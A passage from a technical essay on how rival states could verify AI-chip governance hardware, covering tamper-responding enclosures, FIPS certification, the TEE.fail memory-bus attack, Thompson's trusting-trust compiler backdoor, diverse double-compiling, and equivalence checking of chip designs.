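Even a vendor that no government could bribe or compel would still ship its chips to A. A could then open them, cool them, vary their power supply or probe them while they run, for years if necessary. Most security hardware protects an owner's secrets from a thief with little time, but B needs these chips to keep their keys secret from A, which owns and houses them.

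A can also hide failed attempts. It can disconnect a chip from the network before attacking it, so the chip can't send an alarm. If the attack destroys the chip, A can say it burned out, as some chips do in any data centre.

Tamper-evident packaging shows afterwards that someone opened a device. Tamper-responding packaging detects the attempt as it happens and erases the device's secrets. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that tamper evidence is enough for checking what chips have done, because a party could not open large numbers of them unnoticed. An agreement that restricts what chips can do in future would need packaging that disables them when it detects tampering.

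Tamper evidence alone does not protect attestation keys between inspections. If inspectors examine each chip once a year, an attacker who opened one the day after a visit and copied its key could sign false reports for almost 12 months before anyone saw the damage. A working tamper-responding enclosure would have erased the key before the attacker could copy it.

### Seals

A seal is a tag, wire loop or coating that breaks or deforms when someone opens whatever it is attached to. It has no sensor and triggers no response, so it works only if an inspector notices the damage.

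Seals have a poor record. In 2011 the computer scientist Andrew Appel concluded in a case study that New Jersey's use of seals on its voting machines was ineffective. According to *Technical Options*, some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated too, but A probably could not do this to a large fraction of a data centre's chips without being noticed, particularly if there were cameras.

### Conductive meshes

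The hardware security modules that banks and chip factories use often have a film of fine conducting tracks wrapped around their circuit boards. A monitor inside measures the tracks' resistance or capacitance. If a drill cuts a track, the reading crosses a threshold and the module erases its keys. Some modules also detect light or unusual temperatures, according to the CCC talk *Physical Unclonable Functions* (2019). According to the same talk, researchers had questioned the security of these protections and manufacturers had discontinued some of them.

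The best meshes have a good public record. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues knew of no published real-world attack that had succeeded against a state-of-the-art module. They also cite an analysis that found good physical protection in the IBM 4758, an older model. However, in 2001 two Cambridge researchers extracted keys from a 4758 through a flaw in its banking software, without touching the mesh. Cheaper devices have a worse record. For example, another Cambridge team used needles to bypass the tamper protection of two card-payment terminals.

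States do not publish their successes, so the lack of public attacks is only weak evidence that a mesh would stop one.

A mesh also needs power for the device's whole life, including in storage and transport. *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018) says that enclosures relied on battery-backed monitoring for decades. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2018), in *PUF-basierter Tamperschutz für Cyber-Physical Systems*, list its drawbacks as weight, flat batteries and a temperature range of only 10 to 35°C. The air leaving an AI server is often hotter than 35°C.

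### Enclosures that act as fingerprints

An enclosure doesn't need a battery if the key depends on the enclosure itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring this for AI chips. The device measures its enclosure each time it starts, derives a key from the measurements and uses it to decrypt its other secrets. If someone has damaged the enclosure, the measurements produce the wrong key and the secrets stay encrypted.

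*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes an envelope about 0.3 mm thick. Two layers of 16 copper electrodes cross inside it, and a circuit measures small differences in capacitance between them. This gives 128 values, which vary from one envelope to the next and contain at most about 560 bits of entropy. A drill 0.3 mm wide destroys two electrodes and about 80 of those bits.

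Heat makes the design difficult. The researchers analysed measurements from 115 covers of a similar type. Warming a cover from 20°C to 60°C shifted some values by up to 1,500 units, while the design divides the range of possible values into steps of 500. The device therefore needs error correction, which may also correct the changes caused by drilling. Garb and colleagues developed a code that tolerates heat and noise but is meant to fail after drilling. In simulations with a 306-bit secret, an attacker who drilled through the cover would still have to do the equivalent of guessing 100 bits.

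The envelope's 128 values may be too few for a stronger guarantee. Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, calculated that a practical design with three-bit readings needs at least 459 values for 128-bit security, and showed that 1,400 would be enough under their assumptions about the damage. These figures are not directly comparable with the envelope's 128 because it uses finer readings.

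Lasers can also make smaller holes, a few tens of micrometres wide, which Garb and colleagues do not expect error correction to detect. They rely instead on a thick casing and on the size of commercially available probes, but a government could make its own probes.

The fingerprint also protects the device mainly while it is switched off. According to *Technical Options*, deriving the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip. The device would also need a faster alarm.

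### Radio sensing

Meshes and envelopes are hard to fit around a whole server. Staat and colleagues instead put two antennas inside a metal case and measured how radio waves travelled between them at 500 frequencies from 2 to 9 GHz. Any object that enters the case changes the reflections. The system compares each measurement with a reference taken when the case was known to be intact, and erases the secrets if the difference is large enough.

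They tested this on a working Dell server for ten days while varying its computing load. A robot repeatedly lowered a needle 1 mm wide to a depth of 40 mm through holes in the lid. With the threshold set high enough to avoid any false alarms, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 holes. A version using radio chips that cost less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108 of them.

These results are encouraging, though the test conditions somewhat favoured the defence. A needle could enter the server through 170 holes, but the researchers limited the long test to the region that the radio waves covered well. Detection was also weaker near the walls. They did not test plastic probes, which would disturb the waves less, and they kept the measuring equipment outside the case, where a real attacker could reach it.

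Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, found that an ordinary fan could cause serious trouble. They used a thinner needle, a desktop computer and a much narrower band of frequencies:

| Set-up | False alarms | Missed needles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
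| Fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, higher threshold, reflections tuned to ignore the fan | 0% | 23% |

The case also contained a panel of 64 small reflectors that a computer could switch individually. The first three rows are averages over 50 random settings of this panel. For the last row, the researchers chose the setting at which the fan made the least difference.

A false alarm does more harm here than in a burglar alarm because it destroys keys. A system that took four measurements a second and gave a false alarm once in a million measurements would erase a server's keys about every three days. It would therefore have to wait for several suspicious measurements in a row before erasing them, which would give an attacker slightly more time.

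### Cooling and repair

Bank security modules produce little heat, but an Nvidia B200 produces up to 1,200 watts, all of which must escape the enclosure.

| Protection | Effect on cooling | Effect on repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seal | Almost none | Someone B trusts must fit and record a new seal |
| Mesh | Heat must pass through or around the film | Nobody can reopen and reseal the mesh, so a repair means a new one |
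| Fingerprint enclosure | As for a mesh, and heat also changes the readings | A new or reopened enclosure needs a new enrolment |
| Radio sensing | Small vents are harmless, but fans disturb the signal | Staff can open the lid and then record a new reference |

*Technical Options* suggests several ways to remove the chip's heat. A very thin, conductive enclosure could sit between the chip and its cooling plate. A larger enclosure could contain both the chip and the plate, with coolant pipes passing through the wall, or with a sealed loop inside that transfers heat to a second loop outside. Air could also flow through a metallised foam that blocks direct lines of sight, though a foam that blocks probes also restricts airflow.

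Small enclosures need to be opened for repairs less often than large ones. If 5% of chips fail each year, an enclosure around a rack of 72 has about a 97% chance of at least one failure within a year. The operator could avoid opening it by including spares, though these are expensive at current prices. With 80 chips in the enclosure, at least 72 would have about a 98% chance of still working after one year, but after four years about 15 would probably have failed, more than the eight spares could replace.

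Reopening the enclosure also creates a security problem. The envelope that Garb and colleagues describe allows a second enrolment, for instance after transport, and the radio system can record a new reference. If A could do either alone, it could open the enclosure, add a probe, close it and make the device accept the altered interior as normal. Each repair would therefore need B's approval, and probably a visit from inspectors.

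### What the highest FIPS level certifies

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for modules that hold cryptographic keys. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and a joint US-Canadian government programme certifies them at one of four levels. Serious physical requirements begin at level 3.

According to AMD's *Physical Security*, a module that detects tampering must immediately erase its unprotected secrets. Level 3 also requires individually numbered seals. Level 4 extends detection and response to the entire enclosure. The module must protect itself when the voltage or temperature leaves its normal range, and must resist attempts to induce faults.

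The difference between levels can be large. Staat and colleagues describe a level 3 module from Amazon with a hard metal case and a switch that detects when someone removes the cover. Drilling through the side of the case might not trigger the switch. IBM's level 4 module has a mesh around it and voltage and temperature sensors.

Few products reach level 4, the top level. *SpaceTEE* (2017) found that 13 of 332 listed modules met the level 4 physical requirements of the standard's previous version. In April 2025, *Technical Options* found four level 4 devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines.

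A level 4 certificate is good evidence that a module has the required defences and that they passed a laboratory's tests. It does not state how much money or time an attacker would need, certify resistance to an intelligence service, or show that nobody copied the key before the enclosure was closed. The certificate applies only within a boundary that the vendor defines, which might include a security card but not the AI chip beside it. Secrets can also leak from a closed case, and *SpaceTEE* cites experiments that extracted them from unopened computers, in some cases from tens of metres away.

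There is a political problem too. If B is China, the certificate comes from the government of the state that B is checking.

### TEE.fail

AI servers do not normally come in enclosures like these. In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues showed that attacking a server without one can be inexpensive. Their TEE.fail attack observes the traffic between a processor and its memory. The processor encrypts this traffic, but its encryption method leaves patterns in the data visible.

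The researchers extracted Intel attestation keys from fully up-to-date fifth-generation Xeon processors. On AMD's recent Zen 5 server processors, they extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine but did not extract AMD's attestation keys.

The equipment cost less than $1,000, much of it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that the attack also affects Nvidia's chips, because their protected mode relies on the processor's. The researchers could run AI workloads with no protection by using a forged Intel report and an Nvidia attestation borrowed from another computer, so they did not need to extract a key from an Nvidia chip.

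In its advisory on the work of Chuang and colleagues, Intel said it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. The advisory lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise says the company plans no mitigations, because its stated protection does not cover physical attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that a microcode update could not fix the memory encryption on current processors, so the weakness will probably last as long as the hardware.

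The companies' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud provider to guard its buildings, but in an AI agreement, A controls the building.

By 2026 Intel had started to address who has custody of a processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets a data-centre operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. When the developer wrote, Intel had published the specification but had not released the tools, and AMD had announced nothing similar.

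B would learn nothing useful from an endorsement by A's data centre. B might learn something useful from an endorsement by a treaty body whose inspectors guarded the building, but would then be relying mainly on the guards.

TEE.fail also weakens the argument that attackers will lack the right equipment. A reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* accepts that a physical attack could compromise data on unencrypted links between Nvidia chips, but adds that an attacker might struggle to obtain an analyser because the link technology is proprietary. That difficulty would do little to stop a government that could build an analyser or order the vendor to supply one.

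### Rehearsing on copies

Cankaya's warning about rehearsal applies especially well to enclosures, because A may own thousands with the same design. A can practise on spare ones to learn where the tracks run and which regions the sensors miss, and attack an installed chip only once the method works reliably.

The two radio papers disagree about whether an attacker could predict how a probe would change the radio signal. Staat and colleagues assumed this was impossible because the inside of a server is too complicated. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues objected that a determined attacker could build a replica, measure the change, and transmit a signal that cancelled it out. When they simulated this by adding a cancelling signal to their measurements, the altered readings moved close enough to normal that the system would probably have missed the needle.

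Their defence was to switch the 64 reflectors to a random setting that the attacker did not know. An attacker with a replica could then learn what the needle does under any given setting, but not which setting is in use. The attacker's best remaining option was to cancel the average effect, and at the most favourable frequencies the system missed fewer than 10% of needles. But they tested this defence separately from the tuning that made the system ignore the fan, so it is unclear how well the two would work together.

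Randomness of this kind seems the best defense against rehearsal. Manufacturing variation gives each fingerprint enclosure a different key, but the electrodes are in the same places, so A can still learn where to drill by practicing. Varying the layout as well would help, but B would have to be confident that A could not learn the random choices. That raises again the earlier questions about who generated a secret and who kept a copy.

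B might instead try to deny A any copies to practise on, by supplying numbered enclosures and accounting for every one. But A, for its own security, would want to take some apart to check for hidden transmitters before putting them in its data centres, and it could practise on any sample it was able to dismantle. Publishing the design so that both sides can audit it has the same drawback. Staat and colleagues observe that makers of physical protection still tend to rely on keeping their designs secret, which is difficult when two rivals both need to trust the enclosure.

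How well an enclosure has to work depends on how many keys A needs. Suppose that A wanted the keys of 10,000 chips and had practised until only one attempt in 10,000 triggered the enclosure's response. A would have about a 63% chance of triggering at least one. But at a failure rate of 5% a year, about 500 of those chips would fail each year anyway, and a chip disabled by its enclosure would look to B like one more ordinary failure. To tell the difference, B would need an agreement that let it examine every failed chip and its enclosure, and even then A might be able to make an attack look like an accident.

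The enclosure must be much harder to defeat if one stolen key is enough to forge reports for many chips. The Intel key that Chuang and colleagues extracted could sign reports for any machine. If a register tied each key to one known chip, A would have to repeat the attack for every chip it wanted to free for undeclared work.

*Technical Options* concludes that states can probably compromise the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. That seems right, so B should not rely on an enclosure alone to protect a key for years. An enclosure is more useful for making theft take days and specialised equipment instead of minutes, so that guards or cameras are more likely to detect it.

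### What B can learn from its own samples

B can also practice by buying the same enclosures and paying its best laboratories to defeat them. If each protected chip cost $40,000, destroying 100 would cost $4 million, which is very little for a state. But export controls may prevent B from buying A's newest chips, so an agreement would have to guarantee B a supply.

With these tests, B could find the smallest hole that triggers the response, map the regions the sensors miss, and measure the false-alarm rate in a hot rack with its fans running. B could also record how long an attack takes, to help decide how often guards need to inspect the hardware.

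If B's team made 100 independent attempts with one method and all failed, B could be 95% confident that the method works less than about 3% of the time. This bound would not apply to methods the team did not think of, or to A's team after it had practised on 1,000 copies.

B also has to know that the samples match the enclosures in A's data centres. A vendor that favoured A could sell B sound enclosures and install weaker ones for A, perhaps with a hidden maintenance command that switches off the sensors. B should therefore choose its samples at random from A's installed chips, and A would have to let inspectors take them away. Random sampling would still not reveal a command present in every unit unless B's laboratory found it in the circuit or firmware.

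## From compilers to chip design tools: the regress of trust

A hidden command in an enclosure's firmware might be easy to spot in the source code, the text that programmers write. But the chip runs machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from the source, and a dishonest compiler can add instructions that the source doesn't contain. B could inspect the compiler's own source code, but an earlier compiler translated that too. Chip design has a similar problem, because software turns the engineers' description of a chip into the drawing that the factory uses.

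### Thompson's compiler

The classic demonstration comes from *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson (1984). He began with a harmless change to a C compiler that was itself written in C. He wanted it to accept "\v" as the code for a vertical tab, which computers represent by the number 11. The existing compiler did not recognise "\v", so he first wrote 11 into the source and compiled it. Once he had installed the new compiler, he could replace the 11 in the source with "\v". The number no longer appeared in the source, but every later compiler still translated "\v" as 11, because the compiler that built it did.

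A backdoor can survive in the same way. Thompson added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and made it accept an extra password. He then added code that recognised the compiler's own source and reinserted both additions. After compiling this version once, he restored the original source. Anyone who read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, yet each newly built compiler would contain both additions. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) reports that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed.

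Suppose that A's vendor compiled its chip firmware with such a compiler, and the compiler added a few instructions that accept unapproved updates. A and B could both read the firmware's source, rebuild it with the vendor's compiler and get the approved hash, because their builds would contain the same backdoor as the vendor's. Having several states rebuild the firmware before they sign its hash, as suggested earlier, would therefore not help if they all used the same compiler. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) notes that, for software in general, a compromised build process that is reproducible reproduces the malicious file.

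Thompson concluded that you can't trust code "that you did not totally create yourself". Two rival states cannot both meet that standard for the same firmware.

### Compiling twice with a second compiler

If B compiled the firmware with a compiler it wrote itself, the result would have a different hash from the vendor's, because two compilers almost never produce identical machine code, even when neither has been tampered with. B could not tell whether tampering caused the difference. Diverse double-compiling solves this problem by using a second compiler to check the vendor's compiler instead of replacing it. Henry Spencer proposed the idea in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out in detail.

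Call the vendor's compiler X, its published source S, and B's compiler T. In the simplest case, X is supposed to be the result of compiling S with an earlier compiler that was also built from S. B then proceeds as follows:

1. B compiles S with X and checks that the result is identical to X. If it isn't, B is probably missing some detail of how the vendor built X. A match does not show that X is honest, since Thompson's compiler would also reproduce itself.
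2. B compiles S with T. The result, stage 1, is a working compiler.
3. B compiles S again, this time with stage 1. The result is stage 2.
4. B compares stage 2 with X, bit for bit.

Stage 1 and an honest X contain different machine code, because different compilers produced them. But both carry out the instructions in S, so they should produce the same output if B gives each of them S as input. Wheeler compares this to using two different compilers on a program that prints the result of 2 + 2. The compiled programs contain different code, but both print 4. Stage 1 and X output a compiler instead of a number.

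If X contained Thompson's additions, T would not have put them into stage 1, so stage 2 would not contain them either and would differ from X. If the vendor built X with a compiler built from different source, such as an older version of S, B uses that compiler in step 1, compiles its source in step 2, and still compiles S in step 3.

Wheeler proved two main results in formal logic, using a computer program to find the proofs. The first is that if stage 2 equals X and certain assumptions hold, then X corresponds exactly to S. The second is that stage 2 will always equal X if nobody has tampered with anything and the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. A mismatch therefore proves that at least one of these assumptions is false, but the cause could be harmless, such as a date stored in the file.

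The main assumption is that T translates the compiler source correctly. T may be slow, have bugs or even contain a backdoor, as long as neither the bugs nor the backdoor affect how it compiles these files. B must also trust the computer that runs the test and the program that compares the results. Unless somebody has proved T correct, passing the test is, in Wheeler's words, "not a mathematical proof, but more like a legal one".

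To pass the test with a corrupted X, A would have to put a change with exactly the same effect into T. That would be very difficult if B wrote T in secret or chose it after A had delivered X. A could run the same test with its own compiler. If both tests succeeded, each state would have good reason to trust X without trusting the other's compiler. Compilers are therefore one of the few links where two rivals can establish mutual trust through separate checks.

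Wheeler tested the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used in industry, and a small compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted. The test exposed the corrupted one. But Wheeler struggled to recreate the version of GCC in the Linux distribution Fedora, even with help from its sponsor, Red Hat, because distributors do not always record every detail of a build. An agreement should therefore require vendors to record compiler versions, settings and even folder names.

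B would also have to repeat the test for each new version. Otherwise, an attacker could add malicious code to the source of one version, use that version to build the next, and then remove the code from the source. And the test shows only that X matches S, so B still has to read S.

### When the compiler is honest but another tool is not

A compiler is only one of many programs that handle firmware before it reaches a chip. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) carried out a version of Thompson's attack without altering a compiler. They modified one copy of an ordinary utility that removes unneeded information from finished programs, then built the NixOS operating system from clean source code. The change spread to later copies of the utility and to almost every program in the graphical installer, and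 no functional test failed.

Double-compiling as usually practised would miss this, because the same utility would process both X and stage 2. Rebuilding the whole system would also miss it if everyone started from the same compromised files. Wheeler had anticipated the general problem and suggested treating everything that might affect the result, including the operating system, as part of the compiler. That should detect the attack by Malka and colleagues, but B would need independent replacements for dozens of programs as well as a second compiler.

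### Starting from 357 bytes

Another approach is to reduce the amount of software that B must accept without source code. Every build begins with existing programs, called the seed. GNU Guix, a project that builds a complete operating system, at first relied on a seed of about 250 megabytes that nobody could realistically inspect. GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how the developers traced more than 22,000 software packages back to a 357-byte program.

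This program, hex0, only converts each pair of hexadecimal digits it reads into one byte, ignoring any comments. For example, it turns the line "58 # POP_EAX" into the single byte 58, which is the instruction for an Intel-type processor to fetch a number from memory. The source of hex0 is its own 357 bytes in this notation, with comments, so an engineer with the processor's manual could check all 714 digits by hand.

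The developers use hex0 to build a slightly more capable translator, which builds another, and so on up to a small C compiler. They use that to build a larger C compiler called Mes, then TinyCC, and then old versions of GCC that can build newer ones. B could read the source at each step. *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022) shows how to build the compiler for another language, OCaml, without an earlier copy of itself. This is useful to B because Rocq, a popular program for checking mathematical proofs, is written in OCaml.

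However, the trusted computing base is larger than 357 bytes. When Guix announced the result, the build still relied on a 25-megabyte program to direct the first steps and on an ordinary Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. *live-bootstrap*, a related project, starts with a tiny kernel written in the same hexadecimal notation. But its developers acknowledge that users still need another computer to prepare the files, and call this an unsolved problem.

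B could reduce that risk by preparing the files on several unrelated computers and comparing them. Even then, a processor has to execute the 357 bytes, and nobody can check a modern processor by hand. Thompson warned that a backdoor in microcode, the lowest-level software inside a processor, would be almost impossible to detect.

### From a description to a set of masks

Engineers describe a digital circuit in a language such as Verilog, which looks much like an ordinary programming language. For example, a line might open debugging access only if two numbers are equal. Before a factory can make the circuit, several programs must turn this text into masks, the patterned plates through which the factory projects light onto silicon.

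| Step | Result | What B has to trust | How B could check the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Source code in a description language | The engineers and any programs that write code for them | Read the code and prove facts about it |
| Synthesis | Netlist: a list of logic gates and their connections | The synthesis program and its library of gates | Prove that the netlist matches the source |
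| Adding test circuits | A larger netlist | The program that inserts them | Repeat the proof with test mode off, and review the test circuits separately |
| Placement and routing | Layout: the position of every gate and wire | The placement and routing programs | Work out the netlist from the drawing and compare |
| Mask preparation | Shapes adjusted so that they print correctly | The factory's correction software | Simulate the printed pattern and compare it with the layout |
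| Mask writing | Physical masks | The machine that draws them and its software | Inspect the masks |

A malicious synthesis program could add a few gates that open debugging access when the chip receives a secret number. It would not need to reproduce itself, because changing one important chip would be enough. Outsiders could also compromise a program whose maker is honest. According to *HeisenTrojans* (2023), chip design tools contain millions of lines of code and have bugs that a malicious design file can exploit. B should therefore open A's files only on isolated computers, because inspecting them could otherwise give A a way into B's tools.

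### Why running the tools again is hard

B could try to repeat each step and compare the results, as it would with firmware. Baker and colleagues note that this is difficult because the tools may give different results each time and need a great deal of computing power. They cite Amazon's figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design.

A state could afford the computing. At $0.04 per core-hour, 100,000 cores would cost about $3 million a month. Getting the same result twice is a more serious problem. Placement programs often begin with random choices and divide the work among many processors, which may finish in a different order each time. Changing one early choice can move thousands of gates, so two untampered layouts of the same circuit may look completely different. The vendor could record the random choices and run the software in a slower, repeatable mode, but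 it would have to plan for this before designing the chip.

Repeating the process with the vendor's tools would also repeat any backdoor in them. B would ideally rebuild the tools with a compiler it had checked, but their source code is secret. Most of the software for designing advanced chips comes from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and from Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but based in Oregon. In May 2025, the US government restricted their sales to China, then lifted the restrictions about five weeks later. China could hardly base its verification of American chips on software that the US government can withhold.

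Even a cooperative vendor might not have all the necessary files. Wheeler notes that designers often buy parts of a chip from other companies under contracts that prevent the designers from seeing the details. Factories may also replace or adjust parts of a layout without showing the designer the final version. B would therefore need cooperation from these suppliers and from the factory, which may be in a third country.

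### Proving that two circuits are the same

B can avoid most of these problems by checking the result of each step instead of repeating the step. An equivalence checker takes two descriptions of a circuit and looks for an input that makes their outputs differ. If the checker proves that no such input exists, it no longer matters who wrote the synthesis program or what random choices the program made.

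The source code for a circuit that adds two bits, *a* and *b*, specifies *a* + *b*. The netlist has gates that produce two output bits: *s*, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and *c*, which is 1 if both are. Together they represent the number *s* + 2*c*.

| *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* | *s* | *c* | *s* + 2*c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
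| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The third and last columns agree, so the two descriptions are equivalent. For a larger circuit, the checker uses algebra or logic instead of a table. In this circuit, *s* = *a* + *b* − 2*ab* and *c* = *ab*, so *s* + 2*c* = *a* + *b* for every input at once.

Equivalence checking is much more powerful than testing. Suppose a Trojan responds to a single 64-bit number. Trying every number at a billion a second would take about 585 years, whereas an equivalence checker can find the number by reasoning about the extra gates. *EquivFusion* (2026) demonstrates the procedure on a small arithmetic circuit. Yosys, a free synthesis program, turns the circuit into a netlist of simple gates, and the checker proves that the netlist matches the specification.

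The checker can fail on larger circuits, particularly if synthesis has rearranged them heavily. AI is now helping with such cases. *RTLREX* (2026) describes an AI agent that reconstructs readable source code from a netlist. One example circuit adds 13 products and has 830 input bits, which allow about 10²⁵⁰ possible inputs. When a direct proof fails, the agent suggests which wires in the netlist correspond to which intermediate results in the source. Separate checking programs then prove each match, and the agent combines these smaller proofs into a proof for the whole circuit.

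B has to trust the checking programs but not the AI agent, because a wrong suggestion from the agent only makes a proof fail. Companies mostly use the checkers Conformal and Formality, according to *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025). Cadence and Synopsys, which make these checkers, also sell the synthesis programs whose output B wants to check.

A checker can reduce this dependence by writing out its proof step by step, so that a much simpler program can confirm each step. B could write this program itself and then accept a proof from anyone, even A. These proofs, called certificates, are harder to produce when synthesis has moved a circuit's storage elements, because the two designs no longer match from one clock tick to the next. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026) presents a method for these circuits. On some designs, its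 prototype outperformed a leading tool that produces no certificates, but that tool has techniques the new method cannot yet certify.

### What the proofs leave out

An equivalence proof takes the meaning of each gate from a library. In the EquivFusion example, a short file defines a NAND gate as one that outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. If the physical version of that gate also leaked its inputs through its power consumption, the proof would still succeed. The proof would also miss changes in a transistor's impurities, like those Becker used.

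Test circuits are another gap. Factories need these circuits, which can often read out a chip's internal state, to find defective chips. Engineers usually prove equivalence with the test circuits switched off, so B would need a separate proof that nobody can switch them on after the chip leaves the factory.

The most important gap is that a backdoor in the source will pass every later comparison. B would have to find it by reading the code, which may be deliberately misleading. Wheeler mentions public contests in which programmers wrote code that looked innocent but did something malicious. Reformatting the code or banning confusing constructions easily counters some of their tricks, but a state would probably use better ones.

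B can also try to prove specific facts about the source, for example that the device secret affects outputs only through the approved key calculation. This works best on small designs. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, published a proof in 2009 that its roughly 8,700 lines of C matched its specification, after around 20 person-years of work. Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the work such proofs require, which seems likely because a proof checker can automatically reject an AI system's mistakes. B would still have to decide what to prove, and a backdoor might violate a rule that nobody had thought to write down.

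Looking for suspicious patterns is less reliable. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, inserted Trojan-like changes into netlists of realistic size, and leading machine-learning detectors failed to find them. Newer AI systems may do better at reading both netlists and source code. But if an AI system reports that it found nothing, B has no proof to check and must trust the system's judgement. If the system came from an American company, China would have to trust another vendor.

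### What open designs let a state check

B cannot do any of this without the source, and Nvidia is unlikely to give China the complete design of its best chip. Baker and colleagues observe that thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading AI chip designs, which may reduce the harm from disclosing them, but this would probably not persuade a company. Open roots of trust such as OpenTitan and Caliptra avoid the problem for the small part of the chip they occupy.

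Anyone can download these designs, look for backdoors, simulate them and try to prove that they don't leak secrets. Chinese engineers can do this without permission from AMD, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia, the American companies that started Caliptra. They can also compile the published startup code themselves. If a weakness becomes public, every state learns of it at about the same time.

Publishing a design does not show that a particular chip contains it. A vendor downloads the source code, may modify it, and runs it through its own synthesis and layout programs. The vendor must also connect the block to parts that are usually not open, such as the fuses, the memory and the source of random noise. A chip's report that it contains Caliptra does not prove that it does, because a different circuit could send the same message.

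Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could also be a decoy, present on the chip but with no real control over the rest of it. For example, a second path could load firmware without the published block measuring it, or a hidden circuit elsewhere could read the block's secret. B would therefore have to examine every connection between the block and its surroundings, which means seeing at least some of the vendor's secret design.

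In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) accept that openness is not enough. They want the separate guarantee processor to have a fully open design, and they also want all the parties to be satisfied with the monitoring of its supply chain.

A separate processor would also make the proofs easier. Because it can be small and fairly slow, its makers could use an older manufacturing process, for which open design tools already exist. Yosys can do the synthesis and OpenROAD the layout. Both are free, and B could build them from source with a compiler it had traced back to a tiny seed. These tools are not realistic for designing a leading AI chip, which needs commercial software and a factory's confidential data.

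With an open design of this kind, the two states could agree on a layout as follows:

1. A and B choose a version of the source and publish its hash.
2. Either state, or a company, produces the netlist and layout with any tools it likes.
3. Each state uses its own programs to prove that the netlist matches the source, and that the layout matches the netlist.
4. Each state reviews the source, the test circuits and the library of gates.
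5. Both sign the hash of the layout.

Neither state has to trust the other's software or the software that produced the layout. But their signatures would apply to a file, so B would still have to compare the finished chips with it.

### Whether the regress ends

All of these checks run on computers whose processors were designed with similar tools. In theory, a processor could detect an equivalence checker and falsify its result. Wheeler considers this kind of self-perpetuating hardware attack much less likely than a software one, because a processor handles individual instructions and cannot easily identify the purpose of a whole program. An attacker also has many easier options.

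B can make such an attack harder by repeating the checks on different kinds of processor, preferably including some older than the design. A processor made before the checker was written is unlikely to contain a backdoor aimed at the checker. Old machines would be too slow for a full proof search but might be able to confirm a finished proof.

Suppose B believes there is a 10% chance that A has compromised any one set of tools. If B uses three sets and the risks are independent, the chance that A has compromised all three is 1 in 1,000. In practice the risks may not be independent, since the sets could share a library, a processor or a corrupt employee. In a 1980s experiment, Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

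Wheeler argues that this result does not undermine double-compiling, because two programmers may make the same mistake but are very unlikely to write the same elaborate backdoor by accident. The argument is convincing for compilers but weaker for equivalence checkers, because A does not need to put a backdoor into B's checkers if it can find a mistake they share. A could study the public checkers, look for an unusual piece of Verilog that they all misinterpret, and write a design that exploits the error. B should therefore keep at least one checker secret.

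So the regress still ends in something that B has to trust without proof. But an attack becomes very hard for A, which would have to compromise several independent sets of tools in exactly the same way, including some it has never seen. Wheeler points out that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where a defender has to protect everything and an attacker needs only one weakness.

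That advantage applies only where B has the source, the netlist and the layout. A sensible attacker would hide a flaw in the source, in the physical design of a gate or in the factory's final changes to the masks, instead of in the compiler. Once B has two or three independent sets of tools, it would probably gain more from examining those places than from adding another set.

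## Checking finished silicon against its design

Even if A and B have both signed the hash of a layout, the factory could make something else. B can check by taking finished chips apart and comparing them with the layout. This can reveal changes made after the signing, whether by the factory or by someone who altered the files on their way there, but it will not reveal a backdoor that was already in the layout.

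### Taking a chip apart

A chip has transistors at the bottom and many layers of metal wiring above them, joined by vertical connections called vias. Designers usually build the circuit from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that each do one job, such as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. Filler cells, which do no logic, occupy the gaps between them.

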